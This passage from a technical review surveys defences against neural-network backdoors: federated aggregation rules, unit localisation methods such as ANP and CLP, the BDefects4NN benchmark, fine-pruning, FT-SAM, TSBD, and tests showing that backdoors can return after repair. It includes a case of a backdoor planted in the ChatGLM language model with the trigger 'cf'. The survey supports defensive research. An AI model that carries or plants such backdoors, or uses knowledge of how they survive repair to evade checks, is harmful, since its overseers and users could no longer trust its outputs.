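*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2022) also compares flipping with zeroing, this time on updates. Its own method sets the update to zero wherever the clients disagree, and adds a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of the clients' values before averaging. In the CIFAR-10 test, attackers controlled 20% of the clients and used unusual images that honest clients don't have.

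| Treatment of the updates | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no defence | 71.7% | 67.9% |
| Reverse where clients disagree (RLR) | 45.0% | 65.9% |
| Zero where clients disagree | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Trimmed mean alone | 51.2% | 68.7% |
| Zero where clients disagree, plus trimmed mean | 0.1% | 67.7% |

Reversal beat plain zeroing by about 20 points and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points more, though the two rules may not have used the same threshold for disagreement. On a second task, classifying the sentiment of tweets, neither helped. Attack success was 44.0% with no defence, 44.7% with reversal and 49.3% with zeroing. Zeroing alone is weak because an attacker can dominate the average by sending one extreme value for a weight on which the clients agree. RLR has the same weakness because it reverses only the contested updates. The trimmed mean removes the extreme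 value.

Reversing an update also carries a risk that zeroing it doesn't. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends −0.1 for a contested weight. The average update is still 0.5, but RLR reverses it to −0.5, which moves the weight further in the attacker's direction than the attacker's own update called for. FLAIN carries a similar risk if honest training produced most of a quiet unit's Δw, because reversing Δw removes a useful change and then pushes the weights the opposite way.

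*FedBAP* (2025), which proposes a different defence, tested RLR against three more recent attacks. Backdoor success stayed between 80% and 100%, with clean accuracy around 91%. These results don't carry over directly to FLAIN, because it selects units by their activation and flips their weight updates after training, when the clients can no longer respond.

### Whether backdoor units stay quiet on clean images

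FLAIN relies on the backdoor's units having low activation on clean data. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* by zeroing low-activation channels. They trained networks on MNIST with 18 attacks, such as making the network classify a 9 with the trigger as a 5. The clients ranked the 50 channels of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and the server zeroed them, starting with the least active, until accuracy began to drop. Attack success fell below 10% in only 5 of the 18 cases, or 7 when the clients voted on which channels to remove instead of ranking them.

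When zeroing channels failed to remove the backdoor, it often failed completely. In the attack from 9 to 5, the server zeroed 39 of the 50 channels, and the backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time. In the attack from 9 to 2, zeroing 36 channels cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that some units serve both the backdoor and normal recognition, so zeroing channels in order of activation reaches those units only after it has damaged the network. The malicious client also took part in the ranking and could have submitted a false one, a problem that FLAIN avoids by using the server's own images.

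Zeroing worked much better on MNIST in Ding and colleagues' tests, and the choice of unit may explain the difference. A channel applies the same weights at every position, so one that detects a few bright pixels in a corner may also respond to strokes of a digit. Each input to the fully connected layer comes from only one position. If the trigger sits near the edge, where MNIST images are blank, the inputs from that position stay low on every clean image, whatever their channels do elsewhere. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, which would fit zeroing's poor results there.

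Wu and colleagues also looked for unusually large weights, and found backdoor weights that they had missed when selecting by activation. For a one-pixel trigger, attack success was still 98.7% after they zeroed low-activation channels, but it fell to 0.4% when they also zeroed the layer's weights more than three standard deviations from the mean. FLAIN doesn't use size to choose units, but flipping the updates has the largest effect on the weights that training changed most.

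*TrojanDam* (2025) aims to reduce the number of idle units available to attackers. It adds images unlike those of the main task to the training data so that idle units receive larger gradients. In its measurements, the mixture more than halved the number of neurons with near-zero gradients, which neither the main-task images nor the added images achieved alone. Unlike FLAIN, it must be applied during training, so it cannot help if the backdoor is discovered afterwards.

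## BDefects4NN (2024): zeroing and fine-tuning tested where the faulty units are known

Zeroing failed against several of the CIFAR-10 backdoors that FLAIN removed, either because the repair was too weak or because it was applied to the wrong units. To find out which, researchers need networks whose backdoored units they already know. Xiao and colleagues built 1,654 such networks, the BDefects4NN database, by training each backdoor into units they had chosen. They could then score a localisation method by how many of the chosen units it finds, and a repair method by how well it works when given exactly those units.

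### Planting a backdoor in chosen units

Xiao and colleagues started from clean classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and German traffic signs. They used two VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and two ResNets, which add shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers. In each layer they ranked the units by how much they contributed to the output on clean images of the attacker's target class. They then worked down the ranking and took one group of units at a time, so some backdoors went into important units and others into unimportant ones. The groups came in four sizes:

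- narrow: one or two units per layer
- small: 5% of each layer
- middle: 10% of each layer
- large: 20% of each layer

Three of the four attacks poison the training data. BadNets adds a patch to the image, Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and TrojanNN uses a trigger designed to strongly activate particular units. For these attacks, the researchers retrained only the chosen units and the final classification layer on poisoned data. The fourth attack, SRA, replaces the chosen units with a separately trained sub-network and cuts its connections to the rest of the network.

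This produced 2,640 candidate networks. The researchers zeroed the chosen units in each one and kept the network only if the attack success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. In the 1,654 networks that remained, the average attack success rate was 99.28%, and zeroing lowered it by 88.79 points. The filter makes it more certain that the labelled units matter to the backdoor, but it also favours zeroing in any later comparison, because it discards the networks in which zeroing did not work.

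### The scores

The score for localisation is the weighted Jaccard index, or WJI, which measures the overlap between the units a method picks and the units that are faulty:

WJI = (share of the backdoor in the faulty units found) × (number of faulty units) / (number of units that are faulty, picked or both)

A unit's share of the backdoor is its contribution to the output on triggered images, divided by the total for all the faulty units. Suppose ten units are faulty and a method picks ten, five of them correctly, so that fifteen units are faulty, picked or both. If the five correct picks together account for 80% of the backdoor, the score is 0.8 × 10/15, or 53%. If they account for only 20%, the score is 13%. A method that finds all ten faulty units and no others scores 100%.

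The two scores for a repair are the drops in attack success rate and in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

### Six ways to find the units

Xiao and colleagues tested six criteria for locating faulty units, two of which use activations. The criterion from fine-pruning picks the units with the lowest average activation on clean images. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the network give the attacker's answer, then picks the units whose activation changes most when that pattern is added to clean images.

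Two more criteria come from general fault-finding in software. Deepmufl makes many slightly altered copies of the network and tests them to find which units affect the error. SLICER picks the units that contribute least to the output on clean images.

The last two criteria, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), which select unusually sensitive units, did much better than the others.

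#### ANP

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that small changes to a network's units can set off a backdoor without any trigger. They multiplied each unit's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ between −ε and ε, and searched for the values that caused the most errors on clean images. Two backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one with the same ε, and most of their wrong predictions were the attacker's target class.

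A unit can output 0 on clean images and still be easy to activate in this way. Suppose its inputs add up to 3 and its bias is −3, so it outputs 0. If ε is 0.4, the search can raise the input sum to 4.2 and the bias to −1.8, and the unit then outputs 2.4. A unit with an input sum of 0.3 and a bias of −0.3 would output only 0.24 after the same proportional change.

To turn this into a localisation method, ANP gives every unit a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its incoming weights. It then looks for the masks that minimise

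α × L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) × max over δ and ξ of L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

L is the loss on clean images, w the weights and b the biases. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second keeps it accurate even under the most harmful changes to its units, so a low mask on a sensitive unit reduces the total. The search alternates between making the changes more harmful and adjusting the masks. At the end it zeroes the incoming weights of every unit whose mask is below a threshold.

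ANP needs little data because it learns one number per unit, and a ResNet-18 has 4,810 units but 11 million weights. With 500 clean images, ANP lowered the success rate of six CIFAR-10 attacks by an average of 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47 points.

#### CLP

CLP needs no images at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a small trigger can only change the network's answer if some units react strongly to a small change in the image. A unit's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between the change in its output and the change in the image. Calculating it exactly is hard, but the weights give an upper limit:

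limit for a unit = (norm of its incoming weights) × (product of the norms of all earlier layers)

The norm of a set of weights is the most they can magnify a change. For a single neuron with incoming weights of 3 and 4, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. All units in a layer share the same earlier layers, so CLP can compare them using only the norms of their own incoming weights. It zeroes every unit whose norm is more than a set number of standard deviations (usually three) above the layer's average.

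Zheng and colleagues found that, in a network with a BadNets backdoor, most of the units the trigger changed most also had unusually high limits. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP lowered the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.67 points. It took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

The threshold could fail if many units in a layer are sensitive. If a fraction p of the units have the same high norm and the rest have the same low norm, the high norm is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the average. This distance is 4.4 standard deviations when the high-norm units make up 5% of the layer, 3 at 10% and 2 at 20%. In this simplified case, a threshold of three standard deviations would miss every backdoor unit if they made up a tenth or more of the layer, however large their weights were.

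### How backdoor size affects localisation

Xiao and colleagues avoided choosing thresholds by giving the methods the number of faulty units in each layer, which a real owner would not know. The exceptions were the two activation criteria, which picked units only in the last hidden layer. The table gives the average overlap on CIFAR-10 across the four architectures, and the average running time.

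| Criterion | Narrow | Small | Middle | Large | Mean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 6 seconds |
| ANP | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% | 36.1% | 6 minutes |
| SLICER | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 41 minutes |
| Deepmufl | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% | 7.2% | 6 hours |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 12 minutes |
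| Lowest activation | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 10 seconds |

The mean of the six criteria is the 17.64% mentioned earlier. CLP fell from 81.83% on narrow backdoors to 18.80% on large ones. Choosing 20% of each layer at random would score about 11% if all the faulty units mattered equally, so CLP was not far above guessing on large backdoors. It probably did worse on these because one or two units need large weights to pass on the trigger's whole signal, while a fifth of the layer can pass it on together with ordinary weights. ANP's score hardly changed with backdoor size, though it was about 22 points lower on average against SRA than against BadNets.

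The two activation criteria could not have scored close to 100%, because they left out the faulty units in every layer but one. That doesn't fully explain their results. The criterion from fine-pruning is based on the assumption that backdoor units are dormant, but Xiao and colleagues put their backdoors into units from across the whole ranking, including some that did a lot of normal work.

CLP's decline was even steeper in a further set of 94 VGG-13 networks backdoored with three other attacks. Against DFST, an attack whose trigger is hard to notice, CLP's overlap fell from 77.28% on narrow backdoors to 3.44% on small ones.

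### Other tests of ANP and CLP

In BDefects4NN the attacker changes only chosen units and the final layer, while ordinary poisoning can change every weight. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested CLP and ANP on networks poisoned in the ordinary way and got much worse results than the methods' inventors did. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average attack success rate over six attacks was 29.33% after CLP and 49.34% after ANP.

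The averages hide large differences between attacks. ANP reduced the success rate of the warping attack WaNet to 1.48% but left a Trojan attack at 100%. CLP reduced the Trojan attack's success rate to 1.19%, but against WaNet it left attack success at 100% and clean accuracy at 10.23%, about what guessing would give. Zheng and colleagues had reported 0.56% attack success and 94.06% clean accuracy for CLP against WaNet, with the same architecture and threshold. The two groups trained their backdoored networks differently, and CLP may be very sensitive to that.

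Iwahana and colleagues also proposed a way to find the backdoor units in the last hidden layer. For each class, they calculate the smallest single change to the layer's activations that would move every clean image into that class. If one class needs an unusually small change, it is probably the attacker's target, and the calculated change shows which units the trigger affects. On all three datasets they tried, the units identified this way matched well with those the real trigger changed most.

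Even so, zeroing the units found in this way left an average attack success rate of 46.02% on CIFAR-10. Iwahana and colleagues reduced the rate to 2.43%, with clean accuracy at 92.24%, by adding the calculated change to the activations of clean images and training the network to still classify those images correctly. However, this retrained the whole network, not just a few units.

ANP also depends on having enough clean images. When Chai and Chen (2022) ran it with only ten in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, the harmful changes to the units caused errors spread over all the classes instead of concentrated on the attacker's class, and ANP no longer removed the backdoor well. In a small VGG network of six convolutional layers, they could hardly find a threshold that removed the backdoor and kept the network accurate. Zeroing one unit cuts off a whole channel,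 and a small network can lose fewer channels before its accuracy drops. This difficulty did not appear in the larger VGG networks in BDefects4NN, where ANP located units better than in the ResNets.

In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) locate backdoor units by running the same triggered image through the faulty network and a clean one, then picking the units whose estimated contribution to the output differs most between the two. This comparison is sensible for research, but an owner who already has a clean version of the network could use that instead. The repair adjusts the chosen units by trial and error rather than by following gradients, so it could change a unit that receives no gradient, as long as the test images include some that set off the backdoor.

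### Repairing the units known to be faulty

Xiao and colleagues repaired the networks by zeroing the located units or by fine-tuning them for ten passes over 5% of the clean training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. They also applied both repairs to the true faulty units and labeled those results PFL, for "perfect fault localization". The table shows the PFL results averaged over the four architectures on CIFAR-10, in percentage points except for the starting accuracy.

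| Backdoor size | Clean accuracy before repair | Drop in attack success, zeroing | Change in clean accuracy, zeroing | Drop in attack success, fine-tuning | Change in clean accuracy, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 87.3% | 95.3 | 0.0 | 93.2 | +1.2 |
| Small | 85.4% | 83.9 | −13.4 | 94.7 | +1.1 |
| Middle | 78.6% | 90.9 | −24.2 | 94.8 | +1.3 |
| Large | 66.1% | 94.8 | −45.8 | 90.2 | +2.3 |

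Zeroing and fine-tuning both removed most of the backdoor at every backdoor size. Zeroing is the better choice for narrow backdoors because it works as well as fine-tuning and needs no training, but it makes the network unusable when the backdoor is larger. In ResNet-18, zeroing the units known to be faulty lowered clean accuracy by 0.20 points for narrow backdoors and by 50.62 points for large ones, to about 21.5%.

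Fine-tuning did not reduce average clean accuracy at any size. But part of its gain may be recovered accuracy, because the networks with large backdoors started far below the clean networks' average of 89.87%.

Fine-tuning used only clean images, and it probably worked because most of the faulty units were active on them. Three of the four attacks retrained units that already helped to classify normal images, so clean images would still activate them and training could overwrite the backdoor. The units' role in normal classification also explains why zeroing so many of them did such damage. The results are weaker evidence about backdoors in dormant units. Zeroing those should do less damage, and fine-tuning should achieve less because training on clean images hardly changes units that those images don't activate.

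### Repairing the wrong units

An owner has to rely on a localisation method to find the faulty units, and the choice of method made much more difference than the choice of repair. Averaged over all six criteria, zeroing lowered attack success by 39.54 points and clean accuracy by 15.29 points, while fine-tuning lowered attack success by 41.45 points and clean accuracy by 10.47 points. Results averaged over the four backdoor sizes varied widely between criteria.

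| Units chosen by | Drop in attack success, zeroing | Change in clean accuracy, zeroing | Drop in attack success, fine-tuning | Change in clean accuracy, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 91.2 | −20.8 | 93.2 | +1.5 |
| CLP | 65.2 | −29.2 | 90.3 | +1.3 |
| ANP | 85.1 | −16.1 | 85.6 | +0.7 |
| SLICER | 33.0 | −14.0 | 32.6 | +1.4 |
| Deepmufl | 28.3 | −29.7 | 34.7 | −15.2 |
| Neural Cleanse | 21.5 | −0.5 | 3.9 | −28.9 |
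| Lowest activation | 4.1 | −2.2 | 1.7 | −22.3 |

Fine-tuning worked much better than zeroing when CLP picked the wrong units. On large backdoors, where CLP's overlap was only 18.80%, zeroing its units lowered attack success by 27 points and clean accuracy by 54. Fine-tuning the same units lowered attack success by 83 points and raised clean accuracy by 2. Zeroing a wrongly picked unit removes its normal function, which fine-tuning can largely preserve.

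Fine-tuning an arbitrary fifth of the network would not have done as well. SLICER had almost the same overlap on large backdoors, at 16.7%, but fine-tuning its units lowered attack success by only 47 points. Many of the units CLP selected that were not labelled faulty may still have been important to the backdoor, because the labels mark only the units the attack was allowed to change, and a backdoor can also use unchanged units.

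ANP's results on small backdoors support the same conclusion. Zeroing the units ANP chose lowered attack success by 93 points and clean accuracy by 5, while zeroing the units labelled faulty lowered them by 84 and 13. ANP checks its choices against clean images while selecting units, so it tends to keep units the network needs.

With the two activation criteria, fine-tuning did more harm than good, lowering clean accuracy by up to 36 points and attack success by less than 7 at every size. Xiao and colleagues attribute the surviving backdoors to faulty units in the layers that these criteria ignored. They don't explain the loss of accuracy. Training only a few units in a single layer may have made them overfit the small sample.

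Zeroing had one clear success with these criteria. On narrow backdoors in VGG-13, zeroing the units that Neural Cleanse selected in the last hidden layer lowered attack success by 84.81 points, while fine-tuning the same units lowered it by 1.57 points. Zeroing worked because the selection included enough of the faulty units to block the trigger's signal just before the output.

One repair's failure would also be easier for an owner to notice. A test on clean images would immediately reveal a loss of 36 points. Zeroing the least active units usually did little harm to clean accuracy but left the backdoor almost untouched, so the repaired network would pass the same test.

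Localisation is even harder outside image classification. Xiao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a lane-detection network for self-driving cars, with two traffic cones as the trigger. The network's predicted direction was off by an average of 0.6 degrees on clean images and 24.8 degrees on triggered ones. The lowest-activation criterion, the only one they could apply directly, had an overlap of 4.10%. Zeroing the units it picked reduced the error on triggered images by 8.51 degrees, and fine-tuning them reduced it by 7.49 degrees, so the car would still have steered badly off course.

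BDefects4NN also tests a backdoor planted in ChatGLM, a language model with 6 billion parameters, that made it label any film review containing "cf" as negative. The units selected by the same criterion had an overlap of 0.26% with the known faulty units. After zeroing, the backdoor still worked 99.63% of the time, and after fine-tuning, the model could no longer classify reviews.

### What the results suggest about flipping

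Xiao and colleagues did not test flipping, so its performance has to be inferred from the results for zeroing. Flipping a unit in the last hidden layer changes the class scores twice as much as zeroing it. On narrow backdoors, zeroing the units known to be faulty barely reduced clean accuracy, and flipping them would probably reduce it little too. Flipping might also remove some of the backdoor that zeroing left behind, especially when localisation had missed a few units.

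On large backdoors, flipping would probably be at least as destructive as zeroing. Zeroing the true faulty units lowered accuracy by 46 points because they also contributed heavily to the network's normal predictions, and flipping would reverse that contribution instead of only removing it. The same is probably true of the units CLP selected on larger backdoors, since many of them were necessary for normal predictions.

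These backdoors also have units in every layer, and flipping all of them could remove the advantage of flipping over zeroing. Suppose a backdoor unit with an activation of 4 feeds a second backdoor unit through a weight of 1. The second unit has an outgoing weight of 2 to the attacker's class, so on a triggered image it outputs 4 and adds 8 to that class's score. If both units are flipped, the second receives −4, its ReLU outputs 0, and the score is the same as if both had been zeroed. If only the second is flipped, it lowers the score by 8. An owner who wants the stronger effect should therefore flip only the units nearest the output, as FeatureRE does, and leave the earlier ones unchanged.

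## Zeroing first and fine-tuning afterwards: from fine-pruning to backdoors that return

Xiao and colleagues tested zeroing and fine-tuning as separate repairs. Fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, first zeroes the units that are least active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean inputs. Later methods keep this order but choose the units differently and change the fine-tuning, because a backdoor can return while the owner fine-tunes the network or when someone trains it again later. A backdoor removed by flipping units may return in the same way.

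### Fine-pruning

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three backdoored networks. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech network classified a spoken digit as the next digit up if the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign network misclassified signs that had a Post-it note on them, with no set wrong answer.

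In all three, some units in the last convolutional layer barely responded to clean inputs but fired on triggered ones. Clean inputs give these dormant units almost no gradient, so fine-tuning alone should leave them unchanged. Zeroing removes them, but it lowers accuracy once it reaches units the network needs for clean inputs. Fine-tuning can then recover the lost accuracy.

Liu and colleagues zeroed the units of that layer one by one, from least to most active. At first this changed nothing, because the least active units responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Attack success collapsed only after they had zeroed 68% to 82% of the layer's units, so the repair was not limited to a few units. The table shows the results of zeroing units until clean accuracy had fallen by four points, of fine-tuning alone, and of combining the two.

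| Network | Attack success, no repair | Zeroing alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, no repair | Clean accuracy, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% | 87.3% |

The speech and traffic-sign results fit the theory, but the face result does not, because fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor completely even though the network had a distinct group of dormant units. This is probably because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. The dormant units' weights may hardly have changed, but changes in earlier layers can stop a trigger from activating those units. Fine-tuning only the located units, as AI-Lancet does, would not have that effect.

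The 28.8% for traffic signs overstates what remained of the backdoor, since even the unpoisoned network in *BadNets* scored about 9% on this measure.

An attacker who expects zeroing can defeat zeroing alone by making the backdoor rely on units that the network also uses for clean inputs. Fine-pruning, which fine-tunes the network on clean inputs after zeroing, still reduced the success of such attacks to 0% for face and speech recognition and 36.6% for traffic signs, because fine-tuning updates the units that clean inputs activate.

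Fine-pruning has worked less well against newer attacks. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes and Backdoor Activeness* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues tested it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate averaged 54.67% after fine-pruning, compared with 34.75% after plain fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-pruning failed to find the backdoor units, which agrees with the tiny overlap that its activation criterion had in BDefects4NN.

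Fine-pruning's results also depend heavily on its settings. Against a BadNets backdoor, it left an attack success rate of 57.13% in Lin and colleagues' tests but 1.14% in Min, Pham and Sun's *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024). Both groups started from a network with 91.32% clean accuracy and 95.03% attack success, so they probably used the same one.

### Making fine-tuning move the backdoor units

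Small gradients, as well as dormancy, can make fine-tuning fail. A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so its loss and gradients on them are small. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data. Attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and the sizes of the units' weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed.

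They also found that the units most affected by the trigger tended to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, uses this to direct the training. Instead of minimising the loss L at the current weights w, it minimises the worst loss nearby:

minimise over w: the maximum over ε of L(w + ε)

Here ε is a small change to the weights. Each training step first finds the change that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient at that altered point, and applies it to the original weights. The size limit on ε is scaled so that the change to each weight is proportional to

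w² × g

where g is the weight's gradient. If two weights of 2 and 0.2 have the same gradient, the larger one therefore changes 100 times as much. This pushes training away from solutions that depend on a few large weights.

Under this formula, a dormant unit's weights don't change in the first part of the step because their gradient is zero. FT-SAM can adjust them only if changes elsewhere in the network make the unit fire.

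FT-SAM did much better than ordinary fine-tuning. In a later comparison, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) reported an average attack success rate of 4.35% after FT-SAM, across seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

### TSBD: resetting weights before fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues combined a more selective form of zeroing with a related kind of fine-tuning. Their method, TSBD ("two-stage backdoor defense"), finds suspect units by deliberately making a copy of the network worse:

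1. Train the copy to increase its loss on clean images until its accuracy falls to 10%, which is what guessing would give on CIFAR-10.
2. For each unit, add up the absolute changes in its weights.
3. In the original network, select the 15% of units that changed most.
4. Pool the weights of those units and set the 70% that changed most to zero.
5. Fine-tune the network on clean images with a penalty on large gradients.

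Training a network to forget in this way is called unlearning. Lin and colleagues compared unlearning on clean images with unlearning on triggered ones, and found that largely the same units changed most in both. They think this happens because backdoor units already have high activations on triggered images, and strengthening them is an easy way to spoil the network's normal answers. A ranking of units by how much they changed overlapped more with the units the trigger affected than the rankings from fine-pruning, ANP or CLP did. But a unit that stayed inactive throughout unlearning would receive no gradient and rank last, so this method could miss the fully dormant units that fine-pruning is designed to remove.

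Suppose a selected unit's three weights change by 0.6, 0.1 and 0. TSBD would probably reset the first weight and might keep the other two. Lin and colleagues tested whether this selectivity helps by resetting more and more units until attack success was almost zero. Clean accuracy fell to between 69.5% and 76.4%, depending on the attack, when they reset every weight of the selected units, compared with between 80.9% and 83.1% when they reset only the most-changed weights in the pool.

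The accuracy lost in the reset makes fine-tuning necessary, and ordinary fine-tuning brought part of the backdoor back. TSBD therefore minimises

L + λ × the size of the gradient of L

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reason for the penalty is that units had larger gradients in backdoored networks than in clean ones. In practice, each step combines 30% of the ordinary gradient with 70% of the gradient at a point slightly uphill, which makes the method a close relative of FT-SAM. The table shows attack success and clean accuracy after each stage. LF uses a smooth, low-frequency trigger, and SSBA uses a different trigger for each image.

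| Attack | Attack success after reset | After ordinary fine-tuning | After penalised fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after reset | After ordinary fine-tuning | After penalised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 80.9% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Blended | 0.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| LF | 0.0% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 82.4% | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| SSBA | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 83.1% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

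Most of the effect on the backdoor came from the reset. The penalty reduced the average amount that returned from 5.3% to 2.1% and did not consistently lower accuracy. Clean images contain no trigger, so fine-tuning on them did not reward the network for responding to one. The backdoor probably returned because the reset weights also served the network's normal task, and relearning that task moved some of them back toward their old values, which reconnected parts of the backdoor that the reset had missed.

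The learning rate during fine-tuning had a larger effect than the penalty. At the usual rate of 0.01, the average attack success rate over eight attacks was 2.2%. It rose to 7.1% at a rate of 0.001 and to 15.4% at 0.0001. For the LF attack it reached 37.0%, although the reset had lowered it to zero. Low rates were less safe, perhaps because fine-tuning then settles on the nearest network that classifies clean images well, which is close to the backdoored one. A rate of 0.1 was too high and reduced average clean accuracy to 79.4%.

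TSBD reduced the average attack success rate to 2.18% on CIFAR-10 and 1.01% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Average clean accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 91.34% before the repair to 91.70%, but fell on Tiny ImageNet from 56.22% to 53.83%. TSBD was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, possibly because the backdoor units then changed less during unlearning. In a VGG network, ANP reduced the attack success rate to 0.93%, compared with 5.06% for TSBD, but its clean accuracy was nearly four points lower.

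### Backdoors that survive a repair

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by briefly retraining repaired networks in a way that exposed them to the backdoor again. If a network had completely lost the backdoor, it should relearn it no faster than an otherwise identical network that was never poisoned.

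The table gives averages over four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. BTI reconstructs the trigger and retrains the network on images that contain the reconstruction. FST resets the final classification layer and retrains the network.

| Repair | Attack success after repair | Attack success after five passes of further training |
|---|---|---|
| None (never-poisoned twin) | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuning on real triggered images with true labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |
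| ANP (zeroing) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Before the further training, the networks repaired with FST looked as safe as the never-poisoned twin. After five passes, their backdoors worked almost as well as they had before the repair. The same training barely changed the twin, so the training was too brief to plant a new backdoor. This is strong evidence that the repaired networks had kept something from the original poisoning.

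The only repair that lasted used triggered images with their true labels, as one might expect from the arithmetic of fine-tuning. But most owners don't have such images, and BTI's reconstructed triggers were not an adequate substitute. AI-Lancet starts its fine-tuning from a real failing image, but it changes only the units it has located, while Min and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network.

To find out why this repair lasted, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original:

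mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × repaired weights

The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored network at t = 0. For most repairs, attack success rose above 20% when t fell below 0.5. For fine-tuning on real triggered images, it stayed at 2% or less and began to rise only when t fell below 0.2. Min and colleagues conclude that most repairs leave the network too close to the backdoored one, so a little training can bring the backdoor back.

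Zhu, Liang and Wu looked for the remaining backdoor in the units' activations. They picked out the units that the trigger affected most in the backdoored network and measured how similarly those units behaved in the repaired one. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" averages the following quantity over the layers:

(similarity of repaired to backdoored − similarity of clean to backdoored) / (1 − similarity of clean to backdoored)

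A value of 1 means that the units respond to triggered images as they did before the repair, and 0 means that they respond as they would in a clean network. For example, if the repaired network has a similarity of 0.8 and the clean network 0.3, the coefficient is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The coefficient stayed high in many networks whose attack success rate was close to zero. It was relatively low after FT-SAM and I-BAU and especially high after FST, which resets the final layer and can therefore disconnect the backdoor units from the output while leaving them active.

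Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested whether an attacker could make a repaired network give the chosen answer again without changing its weights. They succeeded 79.31% of the time on average, but they also succeeded 61.72% of the time on never-poisoned networks. Much of that success therefore comes from image classifiers' general vulnerability to deliberately altered images. The further-training test is better evidence for a surviving backdoor, because the comparable never-poisoned network resisted that training.

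### Repairs designed to last

Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimization (PAM), which pushes the repaired network further from the backdoored one. Like FT-SAM, it calculates each gradient at altered weights and applies it to the current weights. The altered weights lie a short step back toward the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger and the gradient against it is larger. PAM uses clean images and BTI's reconstructed triggers, so it needs no real triggered images.

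In the same CIFAR-10 network, PAM left an average attack success rate of 2.2%, which rose only to 4.6% after the further training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% before the repair to 92.68%. PAM did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where attack success after the further training reached 7.48%, and 14.26% for the SSBA attack. The repair also lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by nearly five points.

ULRL, the method of Min, Pham and Sun, penalises a return to the old weights directly. Like TSBD, it makes the network unlearn clean images and looks for the weights that change most. It does this only in the final layer, where each unit calculates the score of one class, and it resets at most two of those units to random weights. It then fine-tunes the whole network while minimising

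loss on clean images + α × cosine similarity between the reset units' new and old weights

The cosine similarity is 1 if the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point the opposite way. In one network with a blended trigger, attack success fell from 99.92% to 28.09% after three passes and to 0.49% by the eighth. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 1.23% after repair with only 1% of the clean training data. ULRL has not been through Min, Qin and colleagues' test, so these figures don't show whether its repairs last.

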